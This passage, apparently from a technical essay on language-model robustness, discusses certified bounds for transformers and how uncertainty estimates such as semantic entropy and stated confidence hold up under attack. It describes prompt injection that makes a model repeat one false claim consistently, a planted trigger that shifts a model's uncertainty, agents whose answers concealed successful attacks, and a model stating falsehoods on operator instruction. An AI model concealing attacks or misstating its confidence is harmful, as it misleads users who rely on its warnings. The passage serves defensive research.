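At $u = 0$, its slope with respect to $u$ is $(1+2s^2)/3$. This is 1 for $s = 1$, 67 for $s = 10$ and 6,667 for $s = 100$, so no constant $L$ bounds the slope for every input.

Limiting the size of the vectors would make the bound finite, though perhaps too large to be useful. Brau and colleagues describe layers that replace the product with a squared distance, but the bound for these layers gets worse as the text gets longer. They know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. Such a certificate would also cover only small movements of the token vectors, and replacing one word with another may move a vector much further.

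### Uncertainty under adversarial prompts

The simplest uncertainty estimate for a language model is the probability it assigns to its own answer, which is the product of the token probabilities. If each token in a 20-token answer has a probability of 95%, the whole answer has a probability of only 36%, even if every other likely answer means the same thing. A user can also ask the model how confident it is, and the reply is called a *stated confidence*.

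*Semantic entropy*, which Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues tested widely in a 2024 paper, measures how much a model's answers differ in meaning. The system samples several answers to the same question, groups those that imply each other and computes the entropy over the groups. Suppose ten answers all have different wording, but eight mean "Paris" and two mean "Lyon". The entropy is 3.3 bits if every wording counts separately and 0.72 bits if only the meanings count. The method is meant to catch answers that the model makes up differently each time. It can't detect a wrong answer that the model gives every time, because the entropy is then zero.

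If an attacker plants text in a document that leads a language model to repeat one false claim in every sampled answer, semantic entropy is zero, which indicates complete certainty. Carlini and Wagner similarly evaded dropout uncertainty on images by making the random copies of a network agree on a wrong label.

Stephen Obadinma and Xiaodan Zhu reported in 2025 that altered questions and adversarial prompts could badly distort the confidence that models stated, and that common defences helped little. Qingcheng Zeng and colleagues showed in 2024 that an attacker could plant a hidden trigger that changes a model's uncertainty on multiple-choice questions, as measured by its token probabilities, without changing its answer. That attack requires tampering with the model beforehand, so it does not show what a prompt alone can do.

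There seems to be little public evidence on how any of the three estimates holds up under attack in the leading models of 2026, and semantic entropy may be the least tested. Some related results are discouraging. In most of the competition's scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent's final answer also gave no sign of it, so thousands of successful attacks left the user without a warning. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1, the same model as Fable 5.1 with fewer restrictions, followed operators' instructions to state low-harm falsehoods more often than its recent predecessors did. A model's stated confidence is also part of its output, so instructions can presumably change it too.

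A convincing test would have the attacker first cause a wrong answer and then lower the reported uncertainty, as Feng and colleagues did with Bayesian image networks. Prompt-injection tests that measure only wrong answers cannot show whether a system that abstains when uncertain would have stopped the attack.
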